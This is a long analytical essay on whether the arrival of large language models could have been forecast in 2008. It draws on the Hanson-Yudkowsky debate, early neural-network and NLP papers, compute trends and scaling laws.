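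Hanson was right that an AI would need a vast amount of human knowledge, which was probably the most useful idea in the debate for someone in 2008 who wanted to predict language models. But he wrongly thought people would have to enter that knowledge by hand before a program could learn from ordinary writing.

### Whether GPT-3 should have existed

Yudkowsky has argued that reality turned out further from Hanson's position than his own was. In a later discussion quoted by 1a3orn, he said that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson expected an AI to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky recalled having argued that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design. Systems like GPT-3 turned out to be more general and simpler in design than even he had expected.

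1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. The closest passage says that an AI able to replace a person in one demanding job, such as biology research, could also learn many other jobs. This doesn't imply that the AI's design would be simple. Hanson and Yudkowsky did clearly disagree about whether progress would come from a few large insights or many small ones, and 1a3orn leans towards Hanson on this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3.

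A commenter made the strongest case against this reading, arguing that if Hanson's model were right, deep learning should not have worked at all, because each skill would need a lot of custom engineering. The commenter said this view was why Hanson admired Cyc. Another commenter thought that the transformer's key idea was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in using much more computing power.

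The objection is largely fair. Hanson described the mind as a vast structure of interdependent parts and expected it to accumulate modular content. GPT-3's design can be described briefly, it was trained on one task, and its knowledge is spread across its weights. But those weights hold a vast amount of detail that nobody designed, most of it from human writing. Hanson's model fits what GPT-3 contains fairly well, and its main error is about how that content got there.

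Yudkowsky has acknowledged that his model failed here too, writing that deep learning "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued". One reader of the retrospective suggested that deep learning does not fall between the two men's views at all, because it contradicts both in different ways.

### The marks

When the debate turned to Kurzweil's predictions, Hanson said that scoring them fairly requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items for comparison. The debate itself provides the comparison but hardly any probabilities, so judgments of what it got right and wrong are uncertain. If readers can still argue about how a prediction turned out fifteen years later, they have reason to doubt how much it predicted.

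| Model | Date | Capability | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Open: machine intelligence more likely than not by 2108, emulation in 2028–2068 | Fail: programs that use Cyc well before programs that read ordinary text | Partial pass: shared designs and human-made content, but entered by hand | Right direction, no figure, and mostly from 2011 |
| Yudkowsky | Open: the same century, no decade | No mark: no claim about programs that converse | Fail: a few deep insights, little need for human content, though right about Cyc | Fail: a desktop computer would be enough |

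Hanson's followers would have been less surprised by today's AI companies, with their shared designs, enormous computers and huge collections of text. But they would still have expected someone to make use of Cyc or scan a brain. Yudkowsky's followers would have rejected hand-coded facts and expected a general system, but they would have expected it to come from a small group with a brilliant idea.

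Nobody in the debate proposed combining human knowledge, cheap hardware and a common design from Hanson with general ability without hand-coding from Yudkowsky. That combination is a fairly good sketch of a large language model, but it is one of 128 possible combinations of positions on seven disagreements with two sides each.

1a3orn instead concludes that forecasters should rely on ideas that have already produced successful predictions, as Hanson tried to do with economics. That approach worked well for Hanson on the convergence of designs, but much the same approach led him to predict wrongly when he trusted the judgement of older AI researchers and the trends for emulation.

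## What language and machine-learning researchers expected next

Hanson relied on the opinion of older AI researchers when he judged that AI was many decades away. People who were building language and learning systems at the time also wrote down what they expected. These specialists were better placed than anyone else to forecast large language models, and Yudkowsky allowed that a handful of them might have foreseen the move to large networks.

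A large language model has four main ingredients: it is a neural network, it learns by predicting the next word, its developers train it on an enormous scale, and one model does many tasks. By 2008 specialists had published work on all four, but mostly separately, and some who supported one argued against another.

### How neural networks looked in 2008

Many machine-learning researchers preferred kernel machines, such as the support vector machine. A kernel machine compares a new example with stored ones and adds up the similarities, giving some stored examples more weight than others. Its training error has only one low point, so training can find the best weights by steadily reducing the error. A neural network's error can have many low points, and training can stop at one far above the lowest. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, wrote that networks with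 many layers rarely appeared in the literature because people found them hard to train.

Recurrent networks, a natural choice for text, had an even worse reputation. During training, an error signal travels back through the text one step at a time, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps, so the network can't learn that a word depends on a much earlier one. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable. Bengio had helped to prove this in 1994. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) attributed the "near abandonment" of research on recurrent networks to such proofs and to failures in practice. In *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever (2013) likewise wrote that researchers rarely used these networks because they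 believed them difficult to train.

These accounts come from neural-network researchers, who may have exaggerated how neglected they were. But when Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), all at Google, discussed the state of language research in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, they did not mention neural networks, though their examples ranged from logic to support vector machines.

### A general learning method

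Bengio and LeCun wanted a single kind of learning method that could handle most of what animals and people do, including vision, planning and understanding language. Following Hinton, they sorted their colleagues' attitudes into three groups. "Defeatism" meant designing a separate solution by hand for every task, which they considered the most popular approach. "Denial" was the belief that kernel machines were already general enough. "Optimism", which they recommended, meant looking for methods that cover as many tasks as possible with as little hand-made knowledge as possible. They wrote that language researchers were devising features for particular kinds of text, such as spam, job advertisements and financial news, and that a system that needed new manual work for each kind would never be very smart.

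Bengio and LeCun's case against kernel machines was partly mathematical. Suppose a program has to decide whether a string of 20 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so the program can't assume that similar strings have the same answer, and a common type of kernel machine needs at least 2^19 stored examples, about 524,000. A program that works in stages can read the string once and flip its answer each time it reads a 1, which takes 20 steps. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that this is a toy problem, but they thought intelligent behaviour would require similarly complicated functions, and that networks with many layers could represent them compactly.

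They also had experimental evidence. On photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, a support vector machine misclassified 43.3% of the images, while a network with several layers misclassified 7.2% and used about half as much training computation. The comparison gave the network an advantage, because its design took account of how images work while the support vector machine received raw pixels. None of the experiments involved text.

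They used "scaling" in their title to mean that the examples, computation and human labour a method needs should not explode as tasks get harder. They did not propose making networks enormous, as a reader today might assume. They described research on deep networks as in its infancy, with better learning algorithms still to be discovered.

In December 2007 slides summing up a session on deep learning, LeCun (2007) forecast that complex tasks such as vision, speech and language would "ultimately" run on deep hierarchical systems. The forecast was correct, though most of the field disagreed with it. Bengio (2007) told a summer school that year that the most common learning algorithms were severely limited, and that a system would have to learn its abstractions because people could not supply them all. Someone who accepted both views would have expected deep networks to be used for language,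 but would not have known what to train them on.

### Several language tasks in one network

Collobert and Weston (2008), in *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, came closer to an answer. Language researchers usually built a separate program for each task and fed the output of one into the next, so errors accumulated. Collobert and Weston, who worked at NEC's laboratory in Princeton, instead trained one network on six tasks. They cared most about semantic role labelling, or working out who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten.

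As in Bengio's 2003 network, each word had its own list of learned numbers, typically 50 of them. All six tasks could share the table of these lists, but each task had its own upper layers. At each training step, the program chose a task and a random example of it, then adjusted the weights slightly.

One of the tasks needed no human labelling. Collobert and Weston took every 11-word stretch of the English Wikipedia, about 631 million words, and made a false copy of each by replacing the middle word with a random one. The network learned to score the real text higher than the copy. After a week of training on one computer, its table placed "France" nearest to "Spain" and "Italy", and "Xbox" nearest to "PlayStation" and "Dreamcast".

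This task was by far the most useful. With 50 numbers per word, the network mislabelled 17.33% of words when it trained on semantic roles alone and 14.30% when it also used what it had learned from Wikipedia. Collobert and Weston's previous network had mislabelled 16.36%, and a leading method that relied on grammatical analysis of each sentence had mislabelled 16.54%. Adding three of the human-labelled tasks on top of Wikipedia brought no further gain (14.44%). So a reader in 2008 could already have seen that a network learned more about meaning from plain text than from additional expert labelling. Collobert and Weston noted that the field at the time considered grammar mandatory for extracting meaning.

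However, they had turned away from next-word prediction. They noted that Bengio's earlier network aimed to estimate the probability of a word from the words before it, whereas they only wanted a good list of numbers for each word, which they could get with less computation by using the words on both sides. Such a model can't write text. BERT, which also uses the words on both sides, is a closer descendant than GPT-3. The part that learned from Wikipedia was also tiny, with about 1.5 million weights, nearly all of them in the table that stored each word's numbers. There were about 400 words of text for every weight, enough for a far larger network.

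Collobert and Weston called complete understanding of language a "far-distant goal". In a longer version of the work, *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch* (2011), they and their colleagues deliberately disregarded much of what was known about each task and relied mostly on unlabelled text, but they still worked on the same kinds of task, such as tagging parts of speech.

### A trillion words without a network

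In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from a trillion words of web pages. Halevy and colleagues compared this with the carefully edited million-word collection that one of them had used as a student. The web text was full of errors, but they thought its size more than made up for that. They wrote that the web text could support a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

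"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" made a strong case against entering knowledge by hand. One project had encoded part of a chemistry textbook at a cost of $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding a trillion web pages would cost $10^16, more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output. This calculation would have been useful to Hanson, who hoped AI projects would import Cyc's database.

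But they preferred to use the text by memorising it. They reported that in speech recognition and translation, simple models with a lot of data had always beaten elaborate models with less. They advised researchers to use the words people already had for important concepts. Abstract representations with no counterpart in language, which large language models now contain in large numbers, were in their view hard to learn and tended to lose information.

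The advice followed from the evidence researchers had, but that evidence compared
simple models trained on a lot of text with elaborate models trained on little. It didn't show how an elaborate model would perform with a lot of text. Nobody had enough computing power to find out. At the speed of Bengio's network, a single pass through a trillion words would have taken more than 800 years.

They also recommended "nonparametric" models, whose complexity can grow with the data. A blog post with the same title, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), cited this as support for its author's specialty, nonparametric Bayesian statistics. But Bengio and LeCun counted neural networks as nonparametric if researchers choose their size to suit the data, and under that definition the advice fits large language models well. Two specialists could therefore have agreed with the advice in 2009 and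 built entirely different systems.

Halevy and colleagues expected fairly modest results from all this text. Their main examples were inferring that two column headings in web tables mean the same thing, or that an object with passengers and a cruising altitude is probably an aircraft. Norvig, a coauthor, was among the people best placed to imagine more, and he later conceded that many of Kurzweil's predictions had turned out better than his own.

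### Predicting text is compressing it

None of this work explained why a program that predicts words should acquire information about the world, but people interested in data compression had an argument that it would. In 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia, and Matt Mahoney, who wrote PAQ, a leading compression program, ran a benchmark on which such programs could compete.

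A program that predicts text can compress it by giving short codes to likely words. Suppose a text begins "The cow gave" and a model thinks only four words can follow:

| Next word | Probability | Code | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| birth | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| way | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| up | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

Without a model, each of four words needs a two-bit code. With these codes, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. To unpack the file, a second copy of the program runs the same model on the same beginning and gets the same probabilities, so it decodes 0 as "milk". It adds the word to the text and goes on to the next one.

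In general, a word with probability P takes log₂(1/P) bits. If the previous paragraph describes a dairy, a better model might give "milk" a probability of 15/16, and the word would then take about 0.09 bits. (Compression programs can save fractions of a bit by coding long stretches of text together.) Conversely, a three-bit code for a word corresponds to a probability of 1/8, whether or not the programmer thought about probabilities.

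Perplexity measures the same thing on a different scale. Its base-2 logarithm is the average number of bits per word. Bengio's network reduced perplexity from 312 to 252, or from about 8.3 to 8.0 bits per word, so the compressed file would have been less than 4% smaller.

Sutskever and colleagues explained that a program can compress text a lot by learning vocabulary, grammar and shallow associations, such as "milk" often following soon after "cow". Past a certain point, it can only improve by understanding what the text means. For example, knowing what ice is made of helps it predict the word after "She left the ice cube in the sun, and it soon melted into". They cited Hutter for the view that compressing text as well as possible would require understanding "equivalent to intelligence", though they called this speculative.

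This argument is the best reason anyone had in 2008 to expect that next-word prediction would lead to general ability. It explains why a translation company's statistical component might develop into something much broader. But it describes a limit, and doesn't show how close a program must get to that limit before it can answer questions or write an essay. A 4% saving might have come from knowledge of the world or from slightly better grammar. The argument also doesn't imply that a neural network can learn what it needs from text in a reasonable time.

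A compression contest also discourages large models. It has to count the size of the program that unpacks the file, or a competitor could hide the whole text inside the program. GPT-3's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, so including them would make the total far larger than an original file of a few hundred megabytes, however well GPT-3 predicted the words. Someone who took the contest seriously in 2008 would have worked on small, ingenious programs.

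### What a network wrote in 2011

Sutskever and colleagues brought next-step prediction back to neural networks. Their recurrent network had 4.9 million weights and predicted text one character at a time. They trained it on about 100 megabytes of text for five days, using eight graphics processors, and thought it was arguably the largest and deepest neural network anyone had trained. At the speed Legg gave for graphics cards in 2009, the training took at most about 2 × 10^19 operations. GPT-3's training took more than 15,000 times as many.

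On Wikipedia text, the network needed 1.60 bits per character. The sequence memoizer, a nonparametric Bayesian model of the kind the blogger favoured, needed 1.66, and PAQ needed 1.51. PAQ combined many small models that its author had chosen because they improved the results, so hand-tuning still beat the largest network available. Judging by the scores alone, a reader had no strong reason to switch to neural networks.

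The text it produced was more impressive. Given "The meaning of life is", the network continued with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", then stopped making sense. This continuation was the most intriguing from fewer than ten attempts. Most of the sentences were grammatical but meaningless, though the network had learned to close brackets and quotation marks about 30 characters after opening them. When Sutskever and colleagues typed the start of a citation with an invented author, "ABC", the network added the year in the correct style, depending on whether a bracket came before the name. An n-gram model can't do this unless it has seen that exact string.

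They also gave the network sets of seven shuffled words from *Anna Karenina*, with two words of context on either side, and checked which of the 5,040 possible orders it rated most probable. This was the correct order 34% of the time, against 27% for the memoizer. Neither test required further training. People later used GPT-3 in much the same way, choosing an input that made the desired answer the most likely continuation, but Sutskever and colleagues treated these tests as a way to find out what the network had learned.

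Ten times as much Wikipedia text improved the score only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits, which suggested to them that a network of this size had learned most of what it could. They ended by saying that brute force alone might possibly achieve a higher standard of performance in larger networks with "millions of units and billions of connections", though this would take considerably more computing power.

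This was a good guess about scale. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many. The guess was also very cautious, and "performance" here meant predicting text. Sutskever and Hinton were on the team that built AlexNet a year later, and Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI, so he at least acted on the idea. Yet the three of them wrote that the quality of the generated text surprised them. It is hard to argue that specialists in 2008 should have expected a network to write so well when the people who built this one did not.

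They were less accurate in predicting how one would be trained. They credited their results to two techniques that developers of large language models don't use: a sophisticated training method that measures the curvature of the error as the weights change, and a new design in which each character selects its own set of connections.

### A swing back to linguistics

Some specialists expected the field to move in another direction. Church (2011), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, thought machine translation would make increasing use of "richer and richer linguistic representations", and that speech recognition would soon need to account for stress. Another version of the essay, Church (2007), is dated May 2007. Church did not oppose statistical methods, and had helped to found the group whose workshops on very large text collections began in 1993, when its members only wanted "a seat at the table".

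Church's pendulum swings between empiricism, which learns from data, and rationalism, which starts from rules and theories of language. A reader's notes on his essay, *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, list empiricism for the 1950s, rationalism for the 1970s, empiricism again for the 1990s, and rationalism, with a question mark, for the 2010s. In the 2010s, translation researchers switched to neural networks and dropped much of what they had been using. Church was recommending that students learn more linguistics, which is different from networks learning rich representations of language by themselves, as these arguably do.

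Two earlier swings are not much evidence for a third. Nothing in the pattern would force the field to swing back on schedule, and cheaper computing kept helping one side. The notes quote a later comment that the prediction was "more of a plea for inclusiveness". That is probably true, and it is a common problem with forecasts by specialists, who often argue for the future they want for their field. LeCun's prediction about deep systems was a similar plea that happened to come true.

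### Did anyone join all four ingredients?

| Work | Neural network | Next-word prediction | Scale | One model for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's network, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Small, for lack of computing power | No |
| Hutter's prize, 2006 | Left open | Yes, as compression | No | Only in the limit |
| Bengio and LeCun, 2007 | Yes | No | Large datasets, but no call for huge networks | Yes, as a goal |
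| Collobert and Weston, 2008 | Yes | Close: judging the middle word | Much text, tiny network | Yes, with separate upper layers |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | No | As n-gram counts | Yes, for text | No |
| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | Yes | Yes, by character | Yes, as a possibility | Only as speculation about intelligence |

None of these works combined all four by 2008. Sutskever and colleagues came very close in 2011 but did not propose that one large text predictor could replace the separate programs for translation, question answering and other tasks.

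A well-read specialist could have assembled the combination in 2008 from the first four rows and Google's work on translation, but would have struggled to choose it over the alternatives. Halevy and colleagues counted three separate choices a language researcher has to make: how to represent knowledge, how to get it into the model, and how to draw conclusions from it. They thought there were dozens of ways to combine the options, and many groups were trying different ones. No group was in a position to test the combination that worked, because the researchers with a trillion words of text distrusted learned abstractions, and those who trusted such abstractions could train only small networks.

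On the four tests, the specialists did much better than the surveys on method and no better on dates:

| Forecast | Date | Capability | Method | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2007 | No mark: "ultimately" | Pass, but broad: vision, speech and language | Right family: deep networks | No mark |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | No mark | Partial pass: interpreting web text, with modest examples | Fail: memorised word sequences | Pass on text, no mark on computation |
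| Sutskever and colleagues, 2011 | No mark | Partial pass: better text prediction | Right family, wrong design: recurrent network | Right direction: billions of connections, no figure for computation |
| Church, 2011 | No mark: no year given | No mark | Fail: richer linguistic representations | No mark |

Researchers understandably gave no dates, since they gain little by promising a result for a particular year. But anyone in 2008 who wanted to estimate when a program might hold a conversation would have had to combine the researchers' ideas with a measurable trend.

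## What trends visible in 2008 predict when they are extended

A forecaster in 2008 needed three estimates to predict from measurable trends when a conversational program would arrive: how much training compute developers would use, how well a model trained with that much compute would predict text, and what a model that accurate could do. In a backtest, each estimate has to come from data available at the time.

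### Training compute before and after 2010

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (95% interval: 17 to 29 months), roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, training compute doubled in less than six months. The research group Epoch AI, in the latest version of its database *Data on AI Models*, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months.

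With the two doubling times rounded to 20 and 6 months, the decade from 2010 to 2020 works out as follows:

- Old trend: 120 ÷ 20 = 6 doublings, and 2^6 = 64 times as much compute.
- New trend: 120 ÷ 6 = 20 doublings, and 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000 times as much.

The old trend therefore falls short by a factor of about 16,000, or about 44,000 without rounding. Statistical uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. The 95% interval for the old trend allows growth of 17 to 133 times over the decade, while the interval for the new trend starts at about 10,000 times.

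Extending the old trend puts a training run of GPT-3's size in 2064. The trend line reached about 2 × 10^14 operations in 2010, and OpenAI used 1.5 billion times as many to train GPT-3. That is between 30 and 31 doublings, which would take 54 years at the old pace. A forecaster interested in language might have started from Bengio's 2003 network, which was well above the line. Extending the trend from there gives 2049, which is still 29 years too late.

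Nobody had drawn this curve in 2008. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems largely by how often later papers cited them and by historical importance, so the early part of the curve also depends on hindsight. That part contains only 19 systems, and a forecaster in 2008 might have picked different ones.

The change was also hard to see while it was happening. When Sevilla and colleagues add the systems of 2010 and 2011 to the old series, the doubling time falls only from 21.3 to 19.6 months. Someone who updated the forecast at the end of 2011, less than a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, would have changed it very little.

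Extrapolation looks worse from 2008 than it would from most other starting years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, counts only two sharp bends in the history of AI, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in the length of tasks that models can complete. A forecaster in 1990 who extended the compute trend to 2000 would have done fairly well.

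### Why the trend broke

Graphics processors caused part of the change, and an informed person could have expected some of it. According to Sevilla and colleagues, researchers had explained by 2005 how useful these chips would be for large machine-learning models, and others had trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. The PC with two graphics cards that Legg described in 2009 was about 200 times as fast as an ordinary desktop processor. A forecaster who included this as a one-time gain would have expected growth of 64 × 200, or about 13,000 times. Actual growth was still 80 times greater.

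This calculation probably overstates the chips' contribution, because some of the systems at the start of the new trend already ran on them. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending. Bengio and his colleagues used 40 processors for three weeks. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 and $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of 2017. No curve available in 2008 showed that companies would pay this much. They paid because they had come to believe larger models would give better results, so a good forecast of training compute required some idea of what the compute would achieve.

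Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* tentatively explains the speed of the change. Between 2010 and 2018, machine-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, which Epoch calls a "compute overhang". Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they trained them on small but rapidly growing clusters of graphics processors. Growth slowed around 2018, perhaps because training runs beyond about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters.

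Translation research had already gone through something similar. Saphra and colleagues describe a brief race to build n-gram models from the whole web, using hardware advances that translation researchers had overlooked. The race ended in 2007 with Google's 2-trillion-token models, which pushed that hardware to its limits. A careful forecaster could have looked for other methods that used very little of the available hardware, and neural language models were an obvious candidate. Bengio's network took about 5 × 10^15 operations to train, while the fastest supercomputer of 2008 could perform six million times as many in a year.

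That comparison suggests a limit on how early GPT-3 could have arrived. If supercomputers kept improving at the pace Legg expected, then by about 2012 the fastest one could complete GPT-3's training in a year. The data of 2008 could therefore support a range from 2012, if someone reserved the world's best computer, to 2064, if researchers continued as before. That range includes 2020, when GPT-3 was released, but it spans 52 years.

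Even with better data, estimates of the growth rate differed widely. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) notes that this estimate rested on only about 15 systems. The same paper discusses a later analysis that put the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 at more than two years, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Over ten years, compute would grow by a factor of 40 billion if it doubled every 3.4 months, but by a factor of 32 if it doubled every two years.

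Extrapolation works much better over a short period in which the trend holds. Epoch AI checked whether data from before GPT-3 would have predicted the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 to 6.9 a year in the earlier data, depending on which models are included. Extending those rates from GPT-3 gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, a range that includes Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10^25. However, Epoch made this check after GPT-4's release, and it covers less than three years.

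### Learning curves known by 2008

The next estimate is how much a model improves with more text and compute. By 2008 researchers had published several learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data.

Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft and had to choose between working on algorithms and collecting more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tested programs on words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principle" and "principal". A program had to guess which word belonged in a gap from the words around it, so any well-edited text already contained the right answers.

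Banko and Brill trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times as much text as anyone had used for this task. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with each tenfold increase in text. None of the methods was close to levelling off at the million words that researchers commonly used. Combining three of the methods by vote improved accuracy on small collections but slightly reduced it on the largest. Banko and Brill suggested that researchers put more effort into larger collections and less into comparing methods on small ones.

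They also warned that very few language tasks come with a billion words of free labels. Next-word prediction does, because each label is the next word in the text. Someone who combined their result with Bengio's network would have had a good reason to train much larger networks on much more text.

But a learning curve can be extended in more than one way. In the choice between "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8% with a million words to 90.2% with a billion. If another thousandfold increase adds the same 8.4 percentage points, the error rate at a trillion words is 1.4%. If it instead cuts the error rate by the same proportion as before, the error rate is 5.3%. Both rules fit the two known results exactly, but their predicted error rates at a trillion words differ almost fourfold. The first rule also cannot hold beyond about three trillion words, where it reaches 100% accuracy.

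The standard score for translation was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with human translations. According to Saphra and colleagues, a curve like Och's had appeared in speech recognition by 2003. Brants and colleagues, whose models followed the same pattern as Och's, introduced a deliberately crude form of smoothing called "Stupid Backoff". If a word sequence is missing from the counts, the program looks up a shorter one and applies a fixed penalty. With enough text, this worked almost as well as Kneser-Ney smoothing, a much more careful method. As in Banko and Brill's experiment, more text made the choice of method less important.

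These curves were good evidence for collecting more text, but each measured one method on one task. Stupid Backoff does not produce probabilities that add up to 1, so a model that uses it has no perplexity. A forecaster who extended the translation curve would have learned nothing about how well a neural network would predict text.

Learning curves for different methods can also cross. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) compares English–Spanish translation systems trained on different amounts of text. With 0.4 million words, a neural system scored 1.6 and a phrase-based system, the older statistical kind, scored 16.4. The neural system overtook it at about 15 million words, and with 386 million words the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based system 28.6. A phrase-based system with an additional two-billion-word language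 model still reached only 30.4.

No one in 2008 could have plotted a curve for neural language models, because no comparable system existed. The closest evidence was mixed. Bengio's network beat n-grams by a smaller margin on his larger collection of text. But *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) reported a gain of more than 2 BLEU points over a strong system from using continuous-space language models, a type of neural network, to re-rank that system's candidate translations. A careful reader had reason to keep following neural networks but could not estimate how fast they would improve.

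### The scaling laws of 2020

OpenAI supplied the missing curve twelve years later. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. When compute is the only limit and developers choose the best model size for it, the loss follows a simple formula:

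loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute in units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the number a machine completes in a day at 10^15 operations per second. GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations are about 3,500 units. Dividing 3.1 × 10^8 by 3,500 gives about 89,000, and raising that to the power 0.050 gives a loss of 1.77, or a perplexity of about 6.

The same formula shows what an error in the compute forecast does to the forecast of prediction error:

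| | Training operations | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of Bengio's 2003 network | 5 × 10^15 | 4.3 | 76 |
| Old trend extended from there to 2020 | 4 × 10^18 | 3.1 | 22 |
| Compute of GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 6 |

The old trend underestimates GPT-3's compute by a factor of more than 70,000 but overestimates its loss by a factor of only 1.75. The exponent is so small that halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute, almost exactly the growth in compute during the 2010s. The table illustrates how sensitive the loss is to compute, using a formula that fits transformers trained on web pages. It does not describe real models of 2003, such as Bengio's network, which had a perplexity of 252 on a different kind of text.

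Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for model size and for the amount of text. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by about 0.95 if there is plenty of text and training. If a model with 1.5 billion weights has a loss of 2.30, one with 3 billion should have a loss of 2.18, and its perplexity should be 8.9 instead of 10.0. The model's shape mattered very little by comparison. Changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. The curves showed no sign of flattening, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

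"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" correctly predicted from its curves that more compute would lower the loss, but it was wrong about how to divide that compute between model size and training text. Its formulas implied that a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that size and text should grow at about the same rate, so each should increase about tenfold. Developers who followed the earlier advice had built models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from.

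Nobody in 2008 could have derived these exponents from theory. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first theory that predicts them for real language models, and it applies only when the amount of training text limits performance. Their formula uses two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Its predictions closely match results from models they trained on two collections of text.

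A laboratory in 2008 could have measured a curve, however. Kaplan and colleagues' smallest models were tiny, and Bengio's 40 processors could have trained a series of increasingly large networks. The curve would have been less impressive than the one from 2020, because a network that reads only the last few words stops improving once it has learned all it can from them. But a forecaster could have learned more about language models from even a short curve for neural networks than from any curve for n-grams.

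### Why perplexity did not reveal abilities

Even if a forecaster in 2008 had known that a language model of 2020 would have a perplexity of about 6, they would still have had to work out what such a model could do.

Perplexity averages over all the words of a text, and an important ability may affect very few of them. Some web pages contain a foreign sentence followed by its English translation, and a model that can translate will predict those English words much better. Suppose such words make up one in 10,000, and learning to translate raises the probability of the correct word from 0.001 to 0.9. The loss on each of these words falls by 6.8, but the average loss falls by only 0.0007. A perplexity of 10 becomes 9.993, so a researcher who looked only at perplexity would not notice the new ability.

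A smooth improvement in the average loss can also produce an abrupt change in the answers. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, not on whether the model ranks a wrong token higher. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.35, a program that always picks the most likely token gets the question wrong. If further training changes these to 0.34 and 0.33, the program gets it right, though the loss on that token has fallen only from 1.20 to 1.08. Yue and colleagues think that ranking helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

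Researchers in 2008 already had evidence that perplexity was a poor guide to usefulness. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) combined the best techniques then known and cut perplexity by 38% to 50% compared with a standard three-word model, but the number of words that a speech recognizer got wrong fell by only 8.9%. A forecaster who relied on this result would have expected even large improvements in prediction to bring modest improvements in products.

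GPT-3 showed how misleading that expectation could be. Its developers trained it only to predict text, most of it English, yet it could translate from French and answer trivia questions after seeing a few examples in its input. In OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers correctly almost every time, while a version with 13 billion weights was right about half the time. Kaplan's formula for model size predicts a perplexity of about 7 for the smaller version and about 5 for the full model. Nobody could have inferred from those two numbers which model could add reliably.

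Forecasters can now do better by studying how existing models perform. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) find that as loss falls smoothly, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. They trained a neural network that used a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens to predict its later accuracy. Across 66 tasks, the average error was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. This method needs results from models that can already do part of each task. In 2008 no language model could answer questions or translate by itself, so there was no accuracy curve to extend. The argument from compression gave a reason to expect such abilities eventually, but it did not link any of them to a particular perplexity.

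### What a careful forecaster could have written

A forecaster in 2008 could have estimated future training compute, though only within a very wide range, and could have predicted that performance would keep improving with more text. A well-supported forecast might have read:

> By 2020, someone will have trained a neural language model with between a thousand and several billion times the compute used for one in 2003. It will predict text considerably better than today's models. Translation and speech recognition will improve. Simple methods trained on more text will often beat sophisticated methods trained on less.

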